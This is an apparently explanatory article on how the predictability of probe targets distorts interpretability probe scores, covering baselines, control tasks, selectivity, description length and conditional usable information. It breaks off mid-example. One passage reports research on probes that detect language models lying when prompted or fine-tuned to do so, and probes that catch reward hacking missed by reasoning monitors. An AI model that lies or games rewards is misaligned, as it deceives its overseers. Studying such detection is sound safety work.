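# How the Predictability of Probe Targets Limits and Inflates Probe Accuracy

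## What a probe score measures

A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity a researcher chooses, such as whether a sentence is true, from a neural network's internal activity. The researcher trains the probe without changing the network. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the quantity. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and neuroscientists use much the same method to decode recordings of brain activity.

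A probe's score depends on both the network and the target, which is the quantity the probe predicts. Some targets are easy to guess from almost any input, while others vary in ways that no predictor could fully capture. The same score can therefore be strong evidence in one experiment and almost none in another, and people who use probes disagree about what to compare it with.

### From activations to a score

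A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that people cannot interpret these numbers in raw form. The representation being tested is the list the probe receives, which comes from one layer and one token position.

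*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a toy task, parity. Jiang trained small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For the string 1 0 1 1, the correct labels are odd, odd, even, odd. Each network has four layers, and each layer produces 128 numbers, called activations, at every position. Jiang froze the trained networks, ran strings through them, and paired the activations at each position with the true parity there. For each layer, Jiang then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the sum into a probability of "odd".

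Jiang split the data by whole strings, training the probe on 80% of them and scoring it on the other 20%. Neighbouring positions in a string share most of their history, so with a split by position, part of the score would have come from strings already used in training. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) similarly keeps all trials from one passage on the same side of the split for its nine-label probe.

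A probe score measures how well a predictor of a particular kind can extract the target from a representation, a property known as decodability. For one of Jiang's networks, a Mamba, probe accuracy on parity was about 0.55 at the first layer, 0.61 at the second, 0.73 at the third and above 0.99 at the last. The input string already fixes every label, so the layers can't add information about parity, but they do change its format. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced linear probes under that name, illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of a file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who has to run from the lion. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the paper's probes had an error of 0.99 on the category of the picture at the raw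 pixels and 0.31 at the last block.

High decodability doesn't show that training made the quantity decodable. Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and R²

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to interpret, but unbalanced labels can inflate it. If 90% of the cases have the same label, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs that label has an accuracy of 0.90.

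Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. For two labels, it is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, the definition used in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of lie detectors for language models. For more labels, it is the average of the accuracies within each label. With two labels, a predictor that always gives the same answer is right on all of one label and none of the other, so it gets 0.50 however unbalanced the data. Jiang labelled the tokens of real Python code by how many brackets were open. Only 7 of 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, low values dominated, and accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 0.55.

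Both metrics also depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Researchers often report AUROC alongside them, which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Cooney and colleagues tested one existing probe on models prompted to lie and on models fine-tuned to lie. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the prompted models to 0.52, close to guessing, on the fine-tuned ones. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Some of the drop in balanced accuracy is probably due to the cut-off, which the researchers had set so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger the probe.

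Where the target is a number instead of a label, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the target)

Perfect predictions give a score of 1. Always predicting the target's average gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that on held-out data gets a negative score.

### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

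In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method for language research, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that ends in a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The number alone can't answer this, so researchers have compared such scores with the score from always guessing the most common label (the majority baseline), with probes on simpler inputs such as fixed word vectors, and with probes on randomly initialised networks. Some also compare them with an estimated upper limit, using human performance or a model built specifically to predict the target.

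The simplest of these comparisons needs only the score of a predictor with no information about the individual case. Write *a* for the probe's accuracy and *c* for that baseline. The chance-corrected score is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect probe. It is also the fraction of the baseline's errors that the probe gets rid of. Take 1,000 cases of which 900 share a label, and a probe with accuracy 0.91. Guessing the common label makes 100 errors and the probe makes 90, so the corrected score is (0.91 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.10. Now take 1,000 cases split evenly between two labels and a probe with accuracy 0.80. Guessing makes 500 errors, the probe makes 200, and the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The lower raw score is the better result by a wide margin.

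Balanced accuracy can disagree with this verdict, because two very different probes can both reach 0.91 on the lopsided data:

| 1,000 test cases | Accuracy | Baseline | Corrected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 split; right on every common case and 10 of the rare ones | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 900/100 split; right on 91% of each label | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 500/500 split; right on 80% of each label | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

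The probe in the middle row clearly detects the distinction, but it makes nearly as many mistakes as blind guessing because it misclassifies 9% of a large group. Its accuracy is too close to that of the probe above it to distinguish the two, with or without the correction. When labels are skewed, it makes sense to report balanced accuracy too, as Jiang did for the Python code.

The formula also doesn't specify what to use for *c*. Jiang used one divided by the number of labels, which puts the four layers of the parity network at 0.11, 0.21, 0.45 and 1.00. This is a natural choice for parity because odd and even are equally common. The choice is less clear for another of Jiang's tasks, in which the input is a sequence of brackets and the label is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10. One divided by the number of labels is 0.09, but the depths are not equally common, and a baseline that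 uses only the position in the sequence scores 0.24. At the first layer of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the corrected score is 0.73 with the first baseline and would be about 0.68 with the second. This difference is modest, but it would be larger for a target whose labels were more unevenly distributed. For a fixed dataset and a fixed *c*, the correction never changes which of two representations scores higher. It is useful for comparing scores across targets with different numbers or proportions of labels, which is what Jiang needed it for.

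R² has a correction of the same form built in, with the target's average as the blind guess. But Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that an R² of 0.6 "may only reflect what the input already gives away". Beating the average or a majority baseline doesn't rule this out. It only shows that the probe does better than guessing with no information, which is easy when the text contains obvious clues.

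### Two things called a ceiling effect

People use "ceiling effect" for two problems with probe scores that have different causes and need different remedies.

One problem is saturation, where the target is so easy that every representation scores near the maximum and real differences between them no longer show. This happened in Jiang's bracket task. Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can recover it from any representation that keeps those two counts. Every architecture reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. Choosing the "best" layer therefore meant breaking a tie, and the result differed between training runs. In the four-layer Mamba, the third layer was chosen in two runs and the fourth in the other two. When Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the activations at the chosen layer,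 the network lost 12 to 14% of its above-chance task accuracy at the third layer and nothing at the fourth. Averaging those figures makes the network appear to vary a lot between runs, when only the choice of layer had varied. A harder target or a fixed rule for ties deals with the problem. Jiang took the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

The other is a limit below 100%, which arises when the available information does not fully determine the target, so even an ideal predictor makes mistakes. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the input indicates the correct one 70% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, with no other information to tell these cases apart. No predictor can then have an expected accuracy above 70%. Using a network's activations doesn't raise this limit because, as Garg notes, a predictor using activations can't outperform the best predictor using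 the network's full input. Wrong labels lower the attainable score in a similar way. Cooney and colleagues could gather only probabilistic evidence that their models disbelieved what they were saying, and they warn that even a perfect lie detector might therefore score below 100%. Neuroscientists often call this kind of limit a noise ceiling.

A hard limit on accuracy makes a good probe look poor. If the highest achievable accuracy is 0.70, a probe at 0.69 has recovered nearly everything it could, yet its chance-corrected score is (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38. This formula assumes that a perfect score of 1 is possible. Replacing the 1 with the actual limit gives (0.69 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.95. Saturation instead produces many scores of 0.99 and 1.00. In both cases, a researcher who looks only at the raw numbers will blame or credit the representation for an effect of the target.

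### What rests on probe scores

Researchers now use probe scores to support claims about what models know, plan and conceal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. It takes this to mean that the model works out a statement's truth by its early to middle layers. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for planning by training probes to predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line before the model had begun writing that line. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes for reward hacking, or collecting a task's reward without doing what its designers wanted, catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. Cooney and colleagues consider a more demanding use, in which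 a safety argument would rest on a statement such as "this model does not believe it has that goal", held with at least 95% confidence, and conclude that current detectors are far from supporting it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs for Google's models, so misreading a score can affect a working monitor as well as a paper's conclusions.

There are four main views on what to compare a probe score with. Some researchers control for the probe itself, for instance by retraining it on random labels and subtracting the score it reaches there. The result is called selectivity. Others count only what the activations add to a baseline input. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, compares how well a model's hidden states and surface features of the text predict whether an answer will be correct. Garg scores a probe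 against a floor (what simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input could predict), and reports how much of the gap the probe covers. The most sceptical researchers trust only causal tests, in which they alter the activations and watch the output. Ma and Rui give this view some support, because they could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in the largest model of each of three families, but swapping those activations changed the rhyme in only one, Gemma-3-27B.

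## Correcting for what the probe itself can learn

A probe is itself a trained model, and some researchers see this as the main source of misleading scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each word in a sentence is labelled as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and most words have one usual tag. A probe that can identify each word from the activations can therefore memorize its usual tag from the probe's own training data, and it will score well even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

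The experiments behind this view date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends that probing studies report a control-task baseline, use the simplest adequate probe, and compare against probes trained on random representations.

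### Probing an untrained network

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) asked which training task teaches a network the most about syntax. They trained LSTMs on translation, language modelling and two other tasks, froze them, and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict 45 part-of-speech tags in newspaper text. They also trained the probe on an LSTM with random weights. As a further baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

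| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | All probe training data | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Best language model | 97.0 | 94.8 |

With all the data, training the network raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. The lookup table gets 10.1% of words wrong. The untrained network makes about 38% fewer errors than the table, and the best trained network about 70% fewer, so a good part of the apparent grammatical knowledge does not depend on training the network.

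Random features do this well because random weights scramble information without destroying much of it. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and different combinations of words produce different activations. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying these combinations and memorising their tags. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words. The untrained networks beat all the trained ones at this, although they were worse at tagging than the trained language models. The results with only 1% of the probe's training data also fit this explanation. The probe then sees too few combinations to memorise, and the untrained network's accuracy falls below the lookup table's, while the language model loses only about two points.

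*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same control to a newer method, which searches a language model's activations for small groups of dimensions that respond to one concept. The paper reports scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on randomly initialised copies. Guessing would give 0.50, and the paper attributes the random copies' higher scores to similarities between input words that survive the random weights.

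However, an untrained network isn't a clean measure of memorisation in the trained one. In Zhang and Bowman's word-naming test, neighbouring words were easier to read from the untrained network than from the trained one, so the untrained network's probe may rely more on memorised words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures memorisation on the very activations under study. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

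1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data.
2. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout the corpus.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same activations and the new labels.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

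A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and recall its label. It can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in its training data, which keeps the best possible control accuracy somewhat below 100%.

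Hewitt and Liang ran this on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer.

| Probe on ELMo layer 1 | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
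| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Moving from the linear probe to the large MLP adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so almost all the extra capacity is for memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it made no useful difference. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did help, though it lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

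The errors also differed. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the status as a name, to make a distinction of its own. If so, the larger probe gives a less faithful picture of the network.

A simple probe isn't always adequate, though. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and the MLP 92.3%. The MLP also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure, so a researcher who maximises selectivity alone may miss it.

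### Two ELMo layers with nearly equal accuracy

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first LSTM layer was slightly better for part-of-speech tagging than its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table gives the linear probe's results for both layers and for an untrained LSTM placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. The control scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
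|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 scores 0.6 points lower on the real tags and 6.0 points lower on the random ones, so its selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The gap on the real tags is smaller because those scores are nearly saturated. Text of this kind is full of easy tokens, whose tags simple statistics already predict, and the lookup table in Zhang and Bowman's experiment tagged about 90% of tokens correctly. That leaves only about ten points to separate one representation from another, and all three had already gained most of them. Their real scores span 0.9 points, while their control scores, which are not crowded near the top, span 10.5. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, so here it depends mostly on the control score, and ranking by selectivity exactly reverses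 the ranking by control accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang reasonably suggest that probes use word identity as a clue to the tag, and that layer 2 makes word identity harder for them to extract. If so, layer 2 reaches nearly the same accuracy with less help from memorised words. This matters for the comparison with the untrained LSTM, because layer 2 is only 0.3 points ahead in raw accuracy, which would suggest that ELMo's training contributed almost nothing. But layer 2's selectivity of 31.4 doesn't establish that it represents parts of speech better than layer 1, since a layer could gain selectivity just by discarding word identity, with no change in how it encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

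### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that saturates less easily. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, 0.5 takes one bit and 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

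The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of obtaining one. Voita and Titov's online code handles this by sending the data in blocks. Sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to encode the second block, then train a new probe on everything sent so far and use it for the third, and so on. The total length for *S* blocks is

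L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1), for i = 1 to S − 1

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *pᵢ* is the probe trained on blocks 1 to *i*. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the amount of data sent roughly doubles at each step, from 0.1% of the dataset to all of it.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits for any representation. With representation A, the probe trained on 100 examples typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and the probe trained on 500 gives it 0.9, for a total of about 405 bits. With representation B, the first probe gives it 0.4 and the second also gives it 0.9, for a total of about 805 bits. The two representations do equally well on the last block, so a standard evaluation could show no difference between them, but the code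 for B is about twice as long because its probe needed more examples to predict the labels well.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a large MLP that had two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

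On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, which would make selectivity negative. But the code for the random tags is much longer, because the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten, even though the random tags had higher accuracy in eight.

Code length also separates layers 1 and 2. Their accuracies are so close that the order changes with the random seed (97.48 and 97.31 in one run, 97.38 and 97.48 in another), but their code lengths differ by about 20%, and that gap is stable across seeds. Code length is more sensitive partly because it distinguishes a probability of 0.6 for the correct answer from one of 0.99, while accuracy counts both as correct. It also includes the early blocks, where the probe has seen little data and the task is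 still hard. Zhang and Bowman had earlier created a similar low-data condition by hand, cutting the probe's training data to 1%.

A second version, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that save fewer bits than they add. For layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes mostly agree, but not always. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. On deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained second layer than for the random one (55 thousand bits against 65 thousand), while the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 thousand against 54.3 thousand).

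Description length still depends on the target. The expected code length can't be less than the uncertainty that remains about the labels once the activations are known, so an erratic target has a long code under any representation. Unbalanced labels shorten the code. If 90% of the labels are the same, a code based on label frequencies alone needs 0.47 bits per label instead of one, a compression ratio of 2.1 without any activations. Researchers who report compression ratios need to subtract this effect first. The method is still in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a time-series model, where a selective probe is expected to fail to compress the control labels.

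### Random labels for targets that aren't words

Control tasks suit targets that belong to individual words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, and most targets of interest in 2026 are of that kind. Some researchers now randomise the label of each example instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes language models for the state of the evidence in documents retrieved to answer a question, with three possible labels. Across 13 models, the probes reached accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.33 with shuffled labels, where accuracy barely varied between models.

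In almost any sound experiment, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance. Shuffling labels across separate examples leaves no pattern that carries over to new ones, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal gains nothing on the test set. Random tags assigned to words are different, because words recur and a probe can memorise a word's tag and use it again on the test set. The shuffle is a useful check for errors such as test data leaking into training, but using it as a correction only subtracts the score for guessing.

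As a control, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer letter. It reports a selectivity above 25 points at one position in a vision-language model and below 10 at another. If no question appears in both the training and test data, the same difficulty applies, and the difference between the two positions would be a difference in raw accuracy. That difference may well be real, but the control would have added nothing to it.

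### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on a small version of GPT-2. They used two ordinary probes and a method that trains no separate classifier. This method learns a string of artificial tokens to put before the text, so that the frozen network itself outputs the part-of-speech tag. They ran all three on the trained network and on a copy with random weights.

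| Accuracy (%) | Trained: real / random tags | Selectivity | Untrained: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 / 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 / 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. From the trained to the untrained network, it drops by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. The two established controls also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, which counts against it, but on the untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, as a probe that learns little by itself should.

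Li and colleagues found random tags harder to learn from an untrained network than from a trained one, while Hewitt and Liang found them easier. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. Subtracting the control score therefore lowers the trained network's score more in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the untrained network's more in Hewitt and Liang's.

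Another weakness of control tasks matters more for target predictability, which is that they take only their vocabulary and label frequencies from the real task. Two targets that share both would have identical control tasks, even if one depended on the word alone and the other on the whole sentence, so that a lookup table would solve only the first.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted parts of speech from Llama-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Their probe reached an accuracy of 0.88 on real tags and 0.54 on random ones, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no context, also reached 0.88. The gap between real and random tags is good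 evidence that the probe wasn't just memorising words one at a time, but it doesn't show that the probe needed anything beyond the word. Real tags are probably easier to learn than random ones because similar words have similar embeddings and tend to share a tag.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties over 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models, and found distortions in both directions. For the distance between a word and the word it depends on, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because this distance depends on context and random word labels were easier to decode. For the frequencies of short word sequences, the test set contained only sequences absent from the training set, so the control probe's R² was below zero and subtracting it made selectivity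 higher than the raw score.

Defenders of control tasks can answer much of this. Hewitt and Liang warned that some layers are easier to memorise from than others, and offered control tasks as a complement to untrained networks. Selectivity is most reliable for choosing between conventional probes on a fixed representation. The large MLP's 92.8% accuracy on random tags is a good reason to prefer the linear probe on the same ELMo layer, regardless of the results on other layers. The results from Li and colleagues are compatible with this use. Logistic regression is more selective than the MLP and also scores lower on the untrained network, so the two controls rank the ordinary probes the same way. Their rankings differ only for prompting, which works through the whole network.

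Comparisons over time are fairly safe too. Wang and colleagues found that control scores hardly changed during training, so for many properties subtracting them just shifted the curve down. They also asked whether a signal in the training loss appeared before the steepest rise in decodability. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the answer in only 2 of 24 cases, so the correction seems harmless but had little effect on their conclusions.

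The best control tests for the specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will make the model succeed on a question. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls, following Hewitt and Liang, gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. A probe can beat chance on the shuffled labels only by learning those rates, so its score estimates how much position alone reveals about the real target.

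## Counting only what a representation adds to a baseline

Control tasks can't measure how well a simpler input would predict the real target. A more direct approach is to train a probe on the simpler input, then add the representation and count only the improvement, called the conditional gain. This works as well for whole sentences as for single words.

### A representation can't contain more than its input

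The theoretical argument comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a representation *R* reveals about a target *T*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the target, which is the average number of bits an ideal code takes to state its value. H(T | R) is the same average when the receiver already knows *R*. If a network computes *R* from a sentence *S*, so that R = f(S), the data-processing inequality applies:

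I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing a sentence can preserve or lose information about the target but can't add any, because anyone who has the sentence could run the network and obtain *R*. Pimentel and colleagues argue that for BERT, a language model from 2018, *R* contains as much information about the target as the sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them.

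BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does, and so would those of an untrained network that keeps every sentence distinct. Since the total says nothing about what the network has achieved, it makes more sense to compare the representation with a restricted part of the input. Pimentel and colleagues do this with a control function *c*, which removes whatever the researcher considers trivial. Theirs maps a word's activations back to the word and then looks up a fixed vector for it, which discards the context. The gain is

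G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The gain equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information *R* provides about *T* beyond what *c(R)* already provides. It counts only the help that context gives with ambiguous words such as "love," which can be a noun or a verb.

To estimate the entropies, Pimentel and colleagues used each probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ *p* for the correct label. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy, so the best available probe gives the tightest estimate. They therefore reject the preference for simple probes. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. The dispute may matter less in practice, because Belinkov reports that control functions and control tasks later proved almost equivalent as criteria, in both theory and experiments.

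Pimentel and colleagues probed a multilingual BERT in 11 languages, choosing the best of 50 MLPs for each estimate. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors that ignore context, and with inputs that only identify the word. The table shows how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains given each type of input. It covers four of the languages, where the tags have an entropy of 3.0 to 3.6 bits.

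| Bits remaining | BERT | fastText | Word identity | Gain over fastText | Gain over word identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is not a very informative target, because the word alone mostly determines it. BERT was ahead in all 11 languages on the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, a target that relies more on context. Its largest lead was 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of that target's entropy.

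The true gain can't be negative, so the negative values must come from estimation error. *R* contains everything in *c(R)*, but a probe with limited training data may fail to extract it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error is small only when the two probes fit their true distributions about equally well. Estimation error also affects the fastText results. A fastText vector is computed from the word, so it can't contain more information than the word's identity, yet it leaves far less uncertainty about the tag. A probe that gets only the word's identity must learn each word's tag separately, and in Tamil it had about 6,300 training words. A probe that gets fastText vectors can apply what it learns about one word to similar words, because their vectors are similar. These experiments evidently measured how much a probe could extract after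 limited training rather than mutual information.

Better probes wouldn't solve this. With perfect probes, the gain would be how much the sentence reveals about the tag beyond what the word reveals. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every network that preserves the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposes a measure that depends on the amount of training data. Under this measure, a network's processing can help, and with very little data, BERT's activations can be worse than no input.

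### Information that a limited probe can use

Conditional probing relies on a different definition, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family *V*, which is the set of predictors that the observer may use. Linear probes are one such family. Let f[R](T) be the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct label after receiving *R*. Then

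H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](T) that any *f* in *V* can reach

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest average that the family can reach without any input. I_V is the usable information, also called V-information. It is never negative, because the definition requires that the family can ignore its input.

If the input is two random binary digits and the target is the parity of their sum, the digits determine the parity, so they have one bit of mutual information with it. A linear probe on the two digits can't do better than assigning each answer a probability of 0.5, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If a network computes the parity and stores it as a single number, the usable information rises to one bit. Usable information rose in the same way across the layers of Jiang's parity network.

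*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is R² multiplied by the target's variance, so an ordinary linear regression score is a special case.

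The definition also makes the choice of probe an explicit part of the claim, since a linear probe measures what is linearly available and a larger probe would measure something different. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between representations.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend usable information to several inputs and turn it into a procedure:

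1. Choose a baseline input *B*, such as a word vector that ignores context, and a family of probes.
2. Train one probe on the baseline followed by zeros. The zeros stand in for the representation and keep the input the same length. Any other constant would do.
3. Train another probe from the same family on the baseline followed by the representation.
4. Score both on held-out data and subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

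If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

For a numerical target, Garg shows that this is proportional to the R² with both inputs minus the R² with the baseline alone.

The usual alternative is to train one probe on the representation and one on the baseline, and subtract their scores. Suppose the baseline alone scores 60%, the representation alone 55%, and the two together 80%. Subtracting the separate scores gives 55 − 60 = −5 points, which suggests that the representation is worse than useless. The conditional gain is 80 − 60 = +20 points. One way to get these scores is for the probes to be right on the following cases out of 100:

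| | Representation right | Representation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 35 | 25 |
| Baseline wrong | 20 | 20 |

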